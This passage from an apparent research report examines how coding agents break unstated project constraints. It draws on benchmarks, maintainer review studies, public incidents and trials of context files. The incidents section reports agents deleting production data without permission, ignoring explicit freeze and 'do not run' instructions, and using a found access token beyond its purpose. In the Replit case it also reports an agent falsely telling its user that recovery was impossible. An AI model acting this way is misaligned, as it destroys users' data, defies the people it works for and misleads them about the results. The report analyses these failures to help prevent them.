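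Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so another run could give different results. If GPT-5.5's two groups of working repairs are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for its 15.9-percentage-point improvement runs from roughly 7 to 25 points. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but "a third" is a rough estimate.

The two groups also contain repairs to different tasks, which matters more for the weaker models. When told the rules, GPT-5.4-mini produced 30 fewer working repairs but only ten more that met both requirements. Its compliance rate could have risen partly because repairs that would have broken the rule no longer worked. GPT-5.5 produced only two fewer working repairs and 35 more that met both requirements, so this can explain little of its improvement.

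The researchers selected tasks in which a natural repair would violate the rule and discarded those in which every plausible repair would satisfy it. The 45.4% therefore does not estimate how often GPT-5.5 breaks constraints in ordinary work. The result is close to the earlier risk model's assumption that an agent satisfies 55% of relevant constraints, but an agent might do better on a typical change.

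*SWE-Gate* is also limited because it moves constraints between projects. The receiving project's maintainers may never have insisted on the rule the benchmark enforces, and an agent might not find evidence of the rule in the project's history. *SWE-Gate* therefore gives a controlled estimate of the effect of one added sentence, but weaker evidence of what agents could have discovered for themselves.

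### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

Maintainers can also object to things that nobody has turned into a rule. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by agents. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. The pull requests addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

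Each maintainer decided whether to accept a patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The decisions were hypothetical, since the projects had resolved these issues long before. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, both of which favoured the agents.

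The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the share of issues on which the agents passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply the following averages:

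| Measure | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| Agent passed the tests | About 58% |
| Maintainers would merge the patch | About 23% |
| The same, adjusted for the human patches | About 33% |

Of the patches that passed the tests, maintainers would have rejected roughly 61% of those written by agents and 32% of those written by humans.

The adjustment matters because some rejections reflect disagreement between reviewers or standards that have changed since the original merge. But it is based on only 47 patches, and METR's confidence intervals do not account for uncertainty in the 68% figure. A simple 95% interval for that figure runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it is unclear whether the project or the reviewer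 was unusually strict.

Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompts could resolve many of the problems, and it does not claim that agents are incapable of meeting maintainers' standards.

### Broken conventions and plain errors

Only some of the rejected patches broke project conventions. METR asked maintainers whether the main reason for each rejection was failure to solve the problem, damage to other code, or poor code quality. It charted the answers for each model but gave no overall percentages. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

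The code quality category combines breaches of a project's standards with code that would be bad anywhere, such as needlessly long functions, so even an exact figure for it would not isolate the effect of missing conventions. The 24-point gap is therefore better read as a rough ceiling on that effect in this sample. The mix of problems changed between models. According to METR, Claude Opus 4 did only slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet overall, but many more of its failures were limited to code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

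METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study published in August 2025, tested a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent on 18 tasks from two of the projects in METR's productivity trial. The agent's success rate on the human developers' tests was 38%, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests in detail and found none ready to merge.

| Problem | 11 pull requests that failed the tests | 4 pull requests that passed |
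|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect core function | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The last column covers only four pull requests, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points. Even so, three of the four had problems with documentation and three with formatting, both of which projects commonly regulate. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four ready to merge. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work could have saved time despite its faults.

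METR did not think the agent needed private knowledge to solve the issues. Both projects communicate in public and document their code well, and METR's staff judged the issues clear enough to solve without further information. It is therefore more likely that the agent failed to find or apply what the projects had recorded than that it lacked unrecorded knowledge.

Rejections in everyday development are even harder to interpret. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started from 9,799 agent pull requests that people had reviewed in popular open-source projects, 63% of which maintainers had merged. The researchers read 353 of the rejected ones in detail.

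Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failed tests or a comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% ended for workflow reasons, such as duplicating another change or becoming inactive. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Some duplicates may result from missing context, for example if a colleague already knew that somebody else was working on the problem. A rejection without a stated reason could also reflect an unstated constraint, but it gives the next agent no explanation to learn from.

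An agent may also have lacked context when its pull request was merged. Peralta and colleagues found that 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests had needed feedback or extra commits from a reviewer. The reviewers often addressed missing tests, the setup of automatic checks or the project's conventions rather than the core function. These pull requests count as successes in the merge rate, even though a reviewer supplied part of what the agent lacked.

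### Comparing the three measurements

The three main studies cannot be averaged into a single violation rate, because they count different things.

| | Yu and colleagues | *SWE-Gate* | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the constraints | Reviews in the same project | Reviews in another project | Maintainers' judgement of each patch |
| Judge | Three language models | Automatic tests | Four maintainers |
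| Human patches for comparison | None | None | 47 |
| Main result | 36% to 43% of patches broke at least one constraint | GPT-5.5 broke the rule in 45% of working repairs without it and 30% with it | Adjusted merge rate 24 points below the test pass rate |
| Main weakness | Judges sometimes disagree with experts | Natural repairs break the rule by design | Mixes missing context with ordinary errors |

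The studies do agree that passing tests is weak evidence that a project would accept a patch. They used different judges, so a flaw in one method is unlikely to explain all the results. *SWE-Gate* offers the clearest evidence on the effect of missing knowledge because its two conditions differ only in the stated rule. The revisions in Yu and colleagues' study also showed an improvement, but it was smaller and the comparison was less careful.

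METR's study is the only one of the three that could reflect tacit knowledge, because a maintainer can reject a patch that feels wrong for the project even if no reviewer has ever explained why. The other two can only test constraints that somebody once put into words. If unrecorded constraints are harder for agents to satisfy, as one would expect, those two benchmarks leave out some of the most difficult cases.

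All three studies also concern changes to open-source code. None tests whether an agent keeps a promise to a customer, leaves a live database alone or gets the right person's approval. The studies are reasonable evidence that test results need a second check, but not a reasonable estimate of how often an agent would break a company's own rules.

### Results from newer models

Later benchmarks suggest that the problem has persisted in newer models. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and three other models on projects' written rules for contributors. They turned the documentation of 12 projects into 823 rules that a program can check. For example, Django requires an issue number in the message describing each saved change, while Flask, another web framework, forbids it. Only 12 of the 823 rules had a close match in another project,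 so an agent cannot rely on general habits.

The agents prepared a complete pull request for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. When they received the address of the documentation and an instruction to consult it, they broke 43.1% of the applicable rules on average. Giving them a file listing the rules instead raised compliance by 8.75 percentage points, which removed about a fifth of the violations. For GPT-5.6 Luna in one of the two harnesses, compliance rose from 51.8% to 67.6%, which removed about a third of its violations, similar to GPT-5.5's result in *SWE-Gate*.

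The agents often did not know the rules because they had not read them. In the first condition, they tried to open the documentation in only 28.9% of runs and obtained some of its text in 12.6%. Some attempts failed for technical reasons, such as a limit on how much text the harness returned. With the list, agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs.

The benefit of the list depended heavily on the kind of rule. These figures are averages across the four models in the harness OpenHands.

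| Kind of rule | Compliance when told where to look | Compliance with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and other conventions for saved changes | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Information accompanying a pull request | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Style of tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Use of AI, such as disclosing it | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Agents followed most programming style rules without help, probably because they had learned common styles in training. Commit conventions are more arbitrary but easy to follow, and giving agents the list of project constraints removed nearly three-quarters of those violations. The list helped much less with rules about AI. Agents that had it still left out required disclosures, so missing knowledge cannot be the main reason they broke these rules.

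These rates are also approximate. A language model wrote the programs that check the rules, and human reviewers accepted 87.2% of a sample. Dang and colleagues took the rules from current documentation but applied them to older versions of the projects, so some rules may not have existed when the original developers fixed the issues. Maintainers may tolerate breaches of their written rules, but the researchers did not ask them.

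*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from the coding-agent company Cognition, describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers who maintain these projects spent over 40 hours on each task and decided which faults would prevent a merge. A patch with any of these faults scores zero, while other patches earn points for qualities such as readability. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set but 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Low scores can reflect functional errors as well as broken conventions, and Cognition has a commercial interest in how people evaluate coding agents.

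In one task, Opus 4.8 broke a constraint in a way that no test of current behaviour would reveal. It had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, it sent only the first line through the function and wrote the others directly to the standard error output. The output looks the same for now, but if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer regarded this as a reason to block the agent's change.

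Snorkel AI (2026) reported results for still newer models in a July update on its benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each achieved what the company calls a "tasteful" solution on 33 tasks (34.7%), but only 13 of those tasks were common to all three. At least one of the models succeeded on 55 tasks, or about 58%, so a team that ran all three could have had a good patch much more often, though someone would still have had to identify it.

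## Incidents in which agents damaged live systems

Evidence of what agents do with access to a company's live data comes mainly from a few public incidents. Customers who lost data or companies defending their products wrote most of the accounts, which often disagree about the cause.

### PocketOS's production database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held the data its customers were working with. The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

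The agent was made by Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found a login credential that did not match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token, a code that works much like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single command. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not prompt for confirmation.

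When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, or read Railway's documentation on the subject.

An experienced colleague would presumably have known which volume held the customers' bookings, and that a login problem in staging was no reason to delete storage. But the company itself lacked some of the relevant knowledge. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes, so nobody at PocketOS could have warned the agent about this in a context file.

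Railway's account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on several points.

| Point | Crane, the day after the deletion | Abdelwahab, some days later |
|---|---|---|
| What the token could do | Every Railway token has full access, and customers cannot limit it | This token had access to the whole account; narrower types existed, but Railway did not make the choice obvious |
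| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they disappeared too | Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site |
| Undoing a deletion | No safeguard of any kind | The dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it, but the route the agent used did not |
| Recovery | A three-month-old backup, and no answer from Railway after 30 hours | All the data |

Abdelwahab is better placed to know which token types Railway offered. But apart from a system for third-party apps, the narrower types limit a token to a workspace, project or environment, not to one kind of action. So a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's data.

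The agent also had relevant rules. In its explanation, it quoted what appear to be rules against guessing and against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user had not requested. Crane says these are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. Deleting a volume is not a command in Git, the program that records changes to code, so the agent did not literally break the second rule. A sensible person would still have hesitated to delete a volume, which is even more destructive. The agent may not have recognised that the rules were relevant, or it may have recognised this and deleted the volume anyway.

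The next morning, rental firms no longer had any record of the customers who arrived to collect vehicles. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings made since then from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reported.

That recovery depended on how the agent had deleted the data. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data inside a database asked for the same help. A reply called the two cases "very different scenarios", because the safeguard that let PocketOS recover its data covers the deletion of a whole volume.

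Some reports of the case contain errors. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor was another company's product and Anthropic supplied the model. Mallett also describes a 30-hour outage. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in the OECD's public incident monitor, does the same. In Crane's statement, the 30 hours refers to how long Railway had gone without saying whether it could recover the data. By then, PocketOS's customers were working again from the old backup.

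### Files behind Windows links

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the project analysed historical data on stock options, and the agent had completed most of its other repairs successfully.

*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that Claude deleted 48,000 files after a developer asked it to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

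The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. A safe script would have removed each link and left its destination alone. The agent's script instead went through the links and deleted the files it found on the other side. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions:

55,550 files deleted − 7,332 in the old mirror = 48,218 in the live project

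The agent evidently assumed that everything inside the mirror's folders belonged to the mirror. A colleague who had set up the mirror would have known that many of its folders linked to the live files. The developer could have stated this project-specific fact in a sentence, but the agent could also have discovered it, because Windows marks junctions in a folder listing. As a general precaution, a careful programmer on an unfamiliar machine would also check for links before deleting a folder and its contents.

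The script also damaged the folder where Git keeps the project's history. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository, and SC Media UK describes the history as unrecoverable. An experienced colleague might have known that the local copy was the only current one and backed it up before running any deletion script.

The agent did not tell the developer that it had broken something until the script had finished. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The developer has since deleted the original post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

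In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports that OpenAI's Codex wiped about 240 GB after being asked to move some source code to another drive. The user had previously redirected personal folders, such as Downloads, to that drive, an unusual arrangement that its owner could easily forget to mention. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and afterwards wrote "Sorry, typo". An agent could avoid that mistake without knowing an organisation's history.

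### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent several days building a web app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had also told the agent not to change any code without permission.

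On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the app's live database. It held entries on thousands of executives and companies, according to Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*. The agent later said it had "panicked", which does not show what it had assumed the command would do.

Missing institutional context explains little here, because Lemkin had told the agent not to touch the database during the freeze. Anyone who had read his instructions would have known this, not only an experienced colleague.

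The agent may no longer have had the rule when it ran the command. The project had been going for nine days, and compaction may have dropped the instruction, as in Wang and colleagues' email experiment. If so, the cause would be a fault in the product's memory, since Lemkin had stated the rule. This explanation is much less plausible in a case Crane mentions, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then immediately ran more commands.

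Replit had also given its agent too much access. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, and that this "should never be possible". Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, described rollbacks as covering database changes, so the agent either did not know this or did not use it. SaaStr confirms that the data was recovered despite the agent's false claim. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the company might have given up on data it could still recover.

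### Two incidents at Amazon

In December 2025, an incident interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud business what they are spending. The Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the result "entirely foreseeable", according to The Stack.

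In its statement on the incident, Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. It denies the newspaper's report of a second outage.

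These explanations could both be true, because an agent whose role is too broad can also make a bad choice. An experienced engineer would presumably have known that recreating the environment would interrupt the service, and might have chosen a smaller repair. But Amazon does not say what the agent was trying to fix or what information it had, so the incident is poor evidence about whether missing knowledge led to the agent's choice.

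A later incident at Amazon's retail business is more informative, although a person made the mistake. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four serious incidents hit the shopping site in one week in March 2026. One kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. The Financial Times had reported that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting.

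Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the one that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems should have limited the effect of the engineer's mistake. It does not identify which incident this was, so the six-hour outage may not have involved AI.

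That argument explains the size of the failure better than it explains the mistake. The tool had access to the organisation's written knowledge, which was wrong. A colleague who worked on the system might have known that the page was out of date, much as the Microsoft developers in LaToza and colleagues' study distrusted old design documents. The engineer might also have trusted the page less than the tool's advice based on it, particularly if the tool did not show the page's age. Amazon does not report what was lost or how it restored the service, but says it has updated its internal guidance.

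### The agents' apologies

In both the PocketOS and Replit cases, the agent's apology attracted almost as much attention as the deletion. Such apologies often name the broken rule and give a motive, as a confession would, but even a plausible account of why the agent ran the commands may not describe the process that produced them. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes other text, from its training and what is in its context window, which may include a record of the commands it ran.

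An agent's explanation can also repeat much of what the question told it. Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin asking the Replit agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and listed its failings. Because the question mentioned the freeze, the answer does not show that the agent had considered the freeze before it deleted the database. The same agent was wrong about the rollback, which was much easier to check than its motive.

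Parts of an agent's explanation can still be useful if somebody can verify them. A log of the PocketOS agent's tool calls could show whether it had opened Railway's documentation, and a copy of its prompt could show which rules it had received. The claim that it "guessed" is harder to test, because the agent could have taken the same actions without considering production at all. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also advises caution because some of the details came from the chatbot.

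### Sorting the causes

The table separates four causes. A technical error here means faulty code or a faulty command that a competent programmer could have avoided without inside knowledge.

| Incident | Missing knowledge | Stated rule ignored | Permissions too broad | Technical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Important: which data the volume held and what the token could do | Partly: rules against guessing and destructive commands | Important: a token for domains could delete data | Possible: the agent did not check the target |
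| Windows links | Contributed: where the links led, and that no other current copy existed | None reported | Contributed: the script could delete files outside the mirror | Main cause: the script followed the links |
| Replit | Little before the deletion; afterwards, how rollback worked | Main cause, unless the harness had dropped the rule | Important: an agent in development could change production data | Unclear |
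| Amazon, Cost Explorer | Unclear | None reported | Main cause, according to Amazon | Unclear |
| Amazon, retail site | Main cause of the bad advice: an outdated wiki | None reported | Safeguards let one mistake spread too far, according to Amazon | None reported |

The entries are judgements, and several causes can each be necessary for the same accident. The agent's wrong assumption would have done no harm if PocketOS's token had been unable to delete volumes, and the agent would probably have left the volume alone, even with that token, if it had known what the volume contained. It therefore makes little sense to attribute, for example, 40% of the incident to missing knowledge.

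Telling the agent one more fact might have prevented the damage in some of these incidents. A correct wiki page would probably have prevented the damage to Amazon's retail site. In the Windows case, a note that the mirror contained links to live files might have been enough, although the agent would still have had to write a script that handled them correctly. At PocketOS, a note identifying the production volume would have helped only if the agent had compared it with the volume it was about to delete. Repeating the freeze instruction to Replit's agent might have helped if the harness had dropped the instruction, but otherwise the agent already had the information it needed.

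Excessive access or weak safeguards appear in every row partly because of how incidents become public. If an agent tries to delete a database without permission to do so, the result is an error message, which does not make the news. Nearly all cases that reach the press will therefore involve an agent or a person with enough access to do damage. Permissions are an obvious place to intervene, but this pattern does not mean that they explain why an agent chose a harmful action.

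### Why the incidents give no rate

Press reports can't show how often agents damage live systems, because nobody knows how many agents run without causing damage or how many accidents their users don't disclose. Suppose the press reports ten serious deletions in a year. If those are one in ten of the total and developers run 100 million agent sessions, there were 100 deletions, or one per million sessions. If they are one in 1,000 and developers run 10 million sessions, there were 10,000 deletions, or one per 1,000 sessions, which is 1,000 times the first rate.

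Collecting more accounts of incidents would not solve this, because public registers such as the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports. They therefore record what journalists notice and can repeat their mistakes. The accounts also don't show whether agents are more dangerous than people, since human developers delete live data by accident too and seldom make the news for it.

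The public cases are also a poor guide to which unstated constraints agents break most often. People notice a deleted database within minutes, and the press is likely to report it. If an agent removes an interface that a sales manager had promised to keep, the customer may not complain for weeks, and the company may settle the complaint privately. If an agent adds `distinct()` to a query, the error may go unnoticed until someone runs the query on the wrong kind of column. Missing knowledge contributes much more to violations like these than it did to the Replit deletion, but they are far less likely to appear in an incident register.

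## Supplying the missing context and enforcing constraints

An organisation can give the agent the knowledge it lacks, or it can use software and permissions to stop the agent from breaking a rule, whether or not the agent understands the reason for it. It is usually easier to start by telling the agent more, since that may take only a sentence in a file.

### Context files, skills, decision records and memory

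A context file is the simplest way to tell every agent the same thing. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) notes that the file's text stays in the prompt throughout a session, so every line takes up space even when it is irrelevant to the task. Ghimire and Damian's *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories, 26.3% of which had instructions for agents. About 74% of the directives gave no reason, which makes it harder to judge when an exception would be acceptable.

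A skill is a package of instructions, and sometimes scripts, for one kind of job, such as adding a column to a database. The harness first gives the model only a short description of each skill, and the agent loads the rest when the description seems to fit its task. A company can therefore keep many skills without filling the context window, but a skill has no effect if the agent fails to recognise the need for it.

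*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) reports that Yahoo has 87 skills that hold institutional knowledge. In Bakal's design, a skill gives a procedure's purpose, steps, tools and constraints. It can also include a validator, a script that checks whether the result meets the organisation's standards. In an anonymous survey, 67 Yahoo engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. This figure is uncertain, because developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how much time AI saved them. It also does not measure whether agents broke fewer rules.

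A decision record is a short account of what a team decided, which alternatives it rejected and why. For the Django bug, the developers could have recorded that `distinct()` fails on some PostgreSQL and Oracle columns and that `Exists()` avoids the problem. An agent usually has to search for such a record or follow a link to it. Ghimire and Damian note that decision records are rare in open-source projects.

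Developers don't have to write an agent's saved notes, or memory, by hand, but they might not check what the agent saves. For example, a developer might tell an agent to skip a test today because a server is down. If the agent saves this as a general preference, it may keep skipping the test after the server recovers.

| Form | Who usually writes it | When the model receives it | How it can fail |
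|---|---|---|---|
| Context file | Developers, or an agent they ask to draft it | At the start of every session | People add rules but seldom delete old ones |
| Skill | Developers or a central team | When the agent thinks the description fits the task | The agent does not load it, or the procedure has changed |
| Decision record | The people who made the decision | When the agent searches for it or follows a link | A later decision replaces it, but nobody marks the old one |
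| Memory | The agent | At the start of a later session, or when the harness retrieves it | The agent saved a mistake or a temporary exception |

### How accurate context files are

Ghimire and Damian compared context files in 3,346 open-source projects with the code they describe. They checked 41,090 references to files and folders and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. The estimate for README files, which are written for people, was 3.5%. When a code change made a reference out of date, someone corrected it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit.

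Rules were less reliable. The researchers also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may import others, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written down. The violations usually came from older code, and nearly all of these rules stayed broken.

Such a rule may describe the design a team wants instead of the one it has. For example, a team that is replacing a library called `moment` might write "do not import `moment`" while many files still import it. Zhu and colleagues found that agents tend to copy nearby code, so the agent may import `moment` despite the rule. The team could reduce this risk by adding that the old files are awaiting replacement and that nobody should copy them.

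These error rates cover only statements that a program can compare with the code. A context file may also name the person who approves changes to billing, or explain what the company promised a customer. This information can go out of date without any change to the repository, so no commit would prompt someone to correct it.

### The ETH Zurich trial

In February 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar published *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a trial of whether context files help agents complete tasks. They used 300 SWE-bench tasks from 11 popular Python projects and built 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had already written context files.

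The researchers tested Claude Code, Qwen Code, and two versions of Codex with different models. Each agent attempted every task both without a context file and with a model-generated one. On the new tasks, each agent also used the developers' own file. The table compares the average results for each type of file with those for no file.

| Context file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
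|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | SWE-bench | −0.5% | +20% |
| Written by a model | New tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers | New tasks | +2.4% | At most +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files, perhaps because developers knew which facts were worth adding.

The agents generally followed the instructions. When a context file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. Agents also ran more tests and read more files when they had context files, which helps explain the extra cost.

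Overviews of the codebase were much less useful. They did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took to reach a file that needed changing. GPT-5.1 mini even searched for the context file and reread it, although the text was already in its prompt. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to necessary instructions that the project does not already document, such as unusual conventions.

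The effect on running time and token use may depend on the set-up. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which AGENTS.md files were associated with a 28.6% shorter running time and 16.6% fewer tokens.

### A trial with two agents

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) describes a smaller experiment from July 2026 that compared different ways of supplying the context. Codex, using GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on 17 tasks from three Python projects. The agents attempted each task three times under each of three conditions: with no context file, with the whole AGENTS.md file in their prompt, and with a set of pages arranged by topic that they could open when needed.

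| Context supplied | Claude Code passed (15 tasks) | Codex passed (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are small and not statistically significant. But Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would detect even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks, so context files could have had a useful effect that this trial did not detect.

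Khatri also examined attempts that had failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents had lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one task, the program needed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code waited for a request to fail and then tried again. The distinction between skill and knowledge is not always sharp, because a maintainer could have asked for early renewal in one sentence, even if an expert would have chosen it unprompted.

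One piece of context did seem to change how an agent worked. The AGENTS.md file for the opshin project included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With the full file it did so 2.44 times, and with the separate pages 1.67 times, and its average working time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri looked for the effect after seeing the results. But the length of a test suite is the sort of fact that a developer knows from experience and may not think to put in a request.

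### Why rules can help without raising test scores

These trials counted a task as successful if the code passed its functional tests, which often leave conventions unchecked. If a context file led an agent to replace `distinct()` with `Exists()`, both versions could pass, leaving the score unchanged. This may explain why the trials seem to conflict with *SWE-Gate*, in which stating a rule removed about a third of GPT-5.5's violations.

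*SWE-Gate* itself would have shown no benefit if it had counted only working repairs, because stating the rule barely changed how many GPT-5.5 produced.

The ETH trial also left little functional information for a context file to add. For the 138 new tasks, the researchers used a model to rewrite vague requests into detailed descriptions of the expected behaviour. This made the tests fairer, but the trial therefore cannot show how much a context file helps when the request omits something important.

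Voria and colleagues studied 621 versions of context files from real projects and 6,541 commits that agents made under them, using automatically generated scripts to check compliance. Agents followed instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into ones they followed consistently and ones they never followed.

That split may be partly due to small samples. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and 26.3% applied to only one, which meant compliance with those could only be 0% or 100%. Many other instructions could not be checked from the finished code. For example, "Run the linter" is clear, but running it may leave no trace in the files.

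*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that a context file has no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed it. Agents may also become less compliant during long sessions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes McMillan's experiment with 1,650 Claude Code sessions, in which the file's structure had no detectable effect on compliance, but compliance became less likely as the agent wrote more functions. McMillan treats the second result as exploratory.

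### OpenAI's experiment with an empty repository

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of a team that tried to put everything an agent needed into its repository. The team started in late August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule that people would write no code by hand. Codex wrote the product, its tests and its documentation, and even the first AGENTS.md file.

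Five months later, the repository held about a million lines. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and a clear structure to work within. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and how to make that visible and enforceable. They then had Codex add the missing tool, document or check.

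They first tried putting all their guidance in one large AGENTS.md file. It took up space that the agents needed for the task and the code, and when it presented everything as important, agents went back to copying nearby patterns. The rules also went out of date quickly, and agents could not tell which ones still applied. One long block of text was also hard to check automatically.

The team replaced the file with an index of about 100 lines that pointed to a folder of documents. These included product specifications, a map of the architecture, design documents marked as verified or unverified, and a list of known shortcuts that needed fixing. For complex work, the agents kept a plan and a log of decisions, which the team stored with the code so that later agents could look up why an earlier one had chosen a design.

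The engineers also had to move knowledge to places where the agents could read it. If they agreed on a design in Slack, the agents could not see the discussion. Lopopolo compares the agents to a new hire who joins three months later and doesn't know about it.

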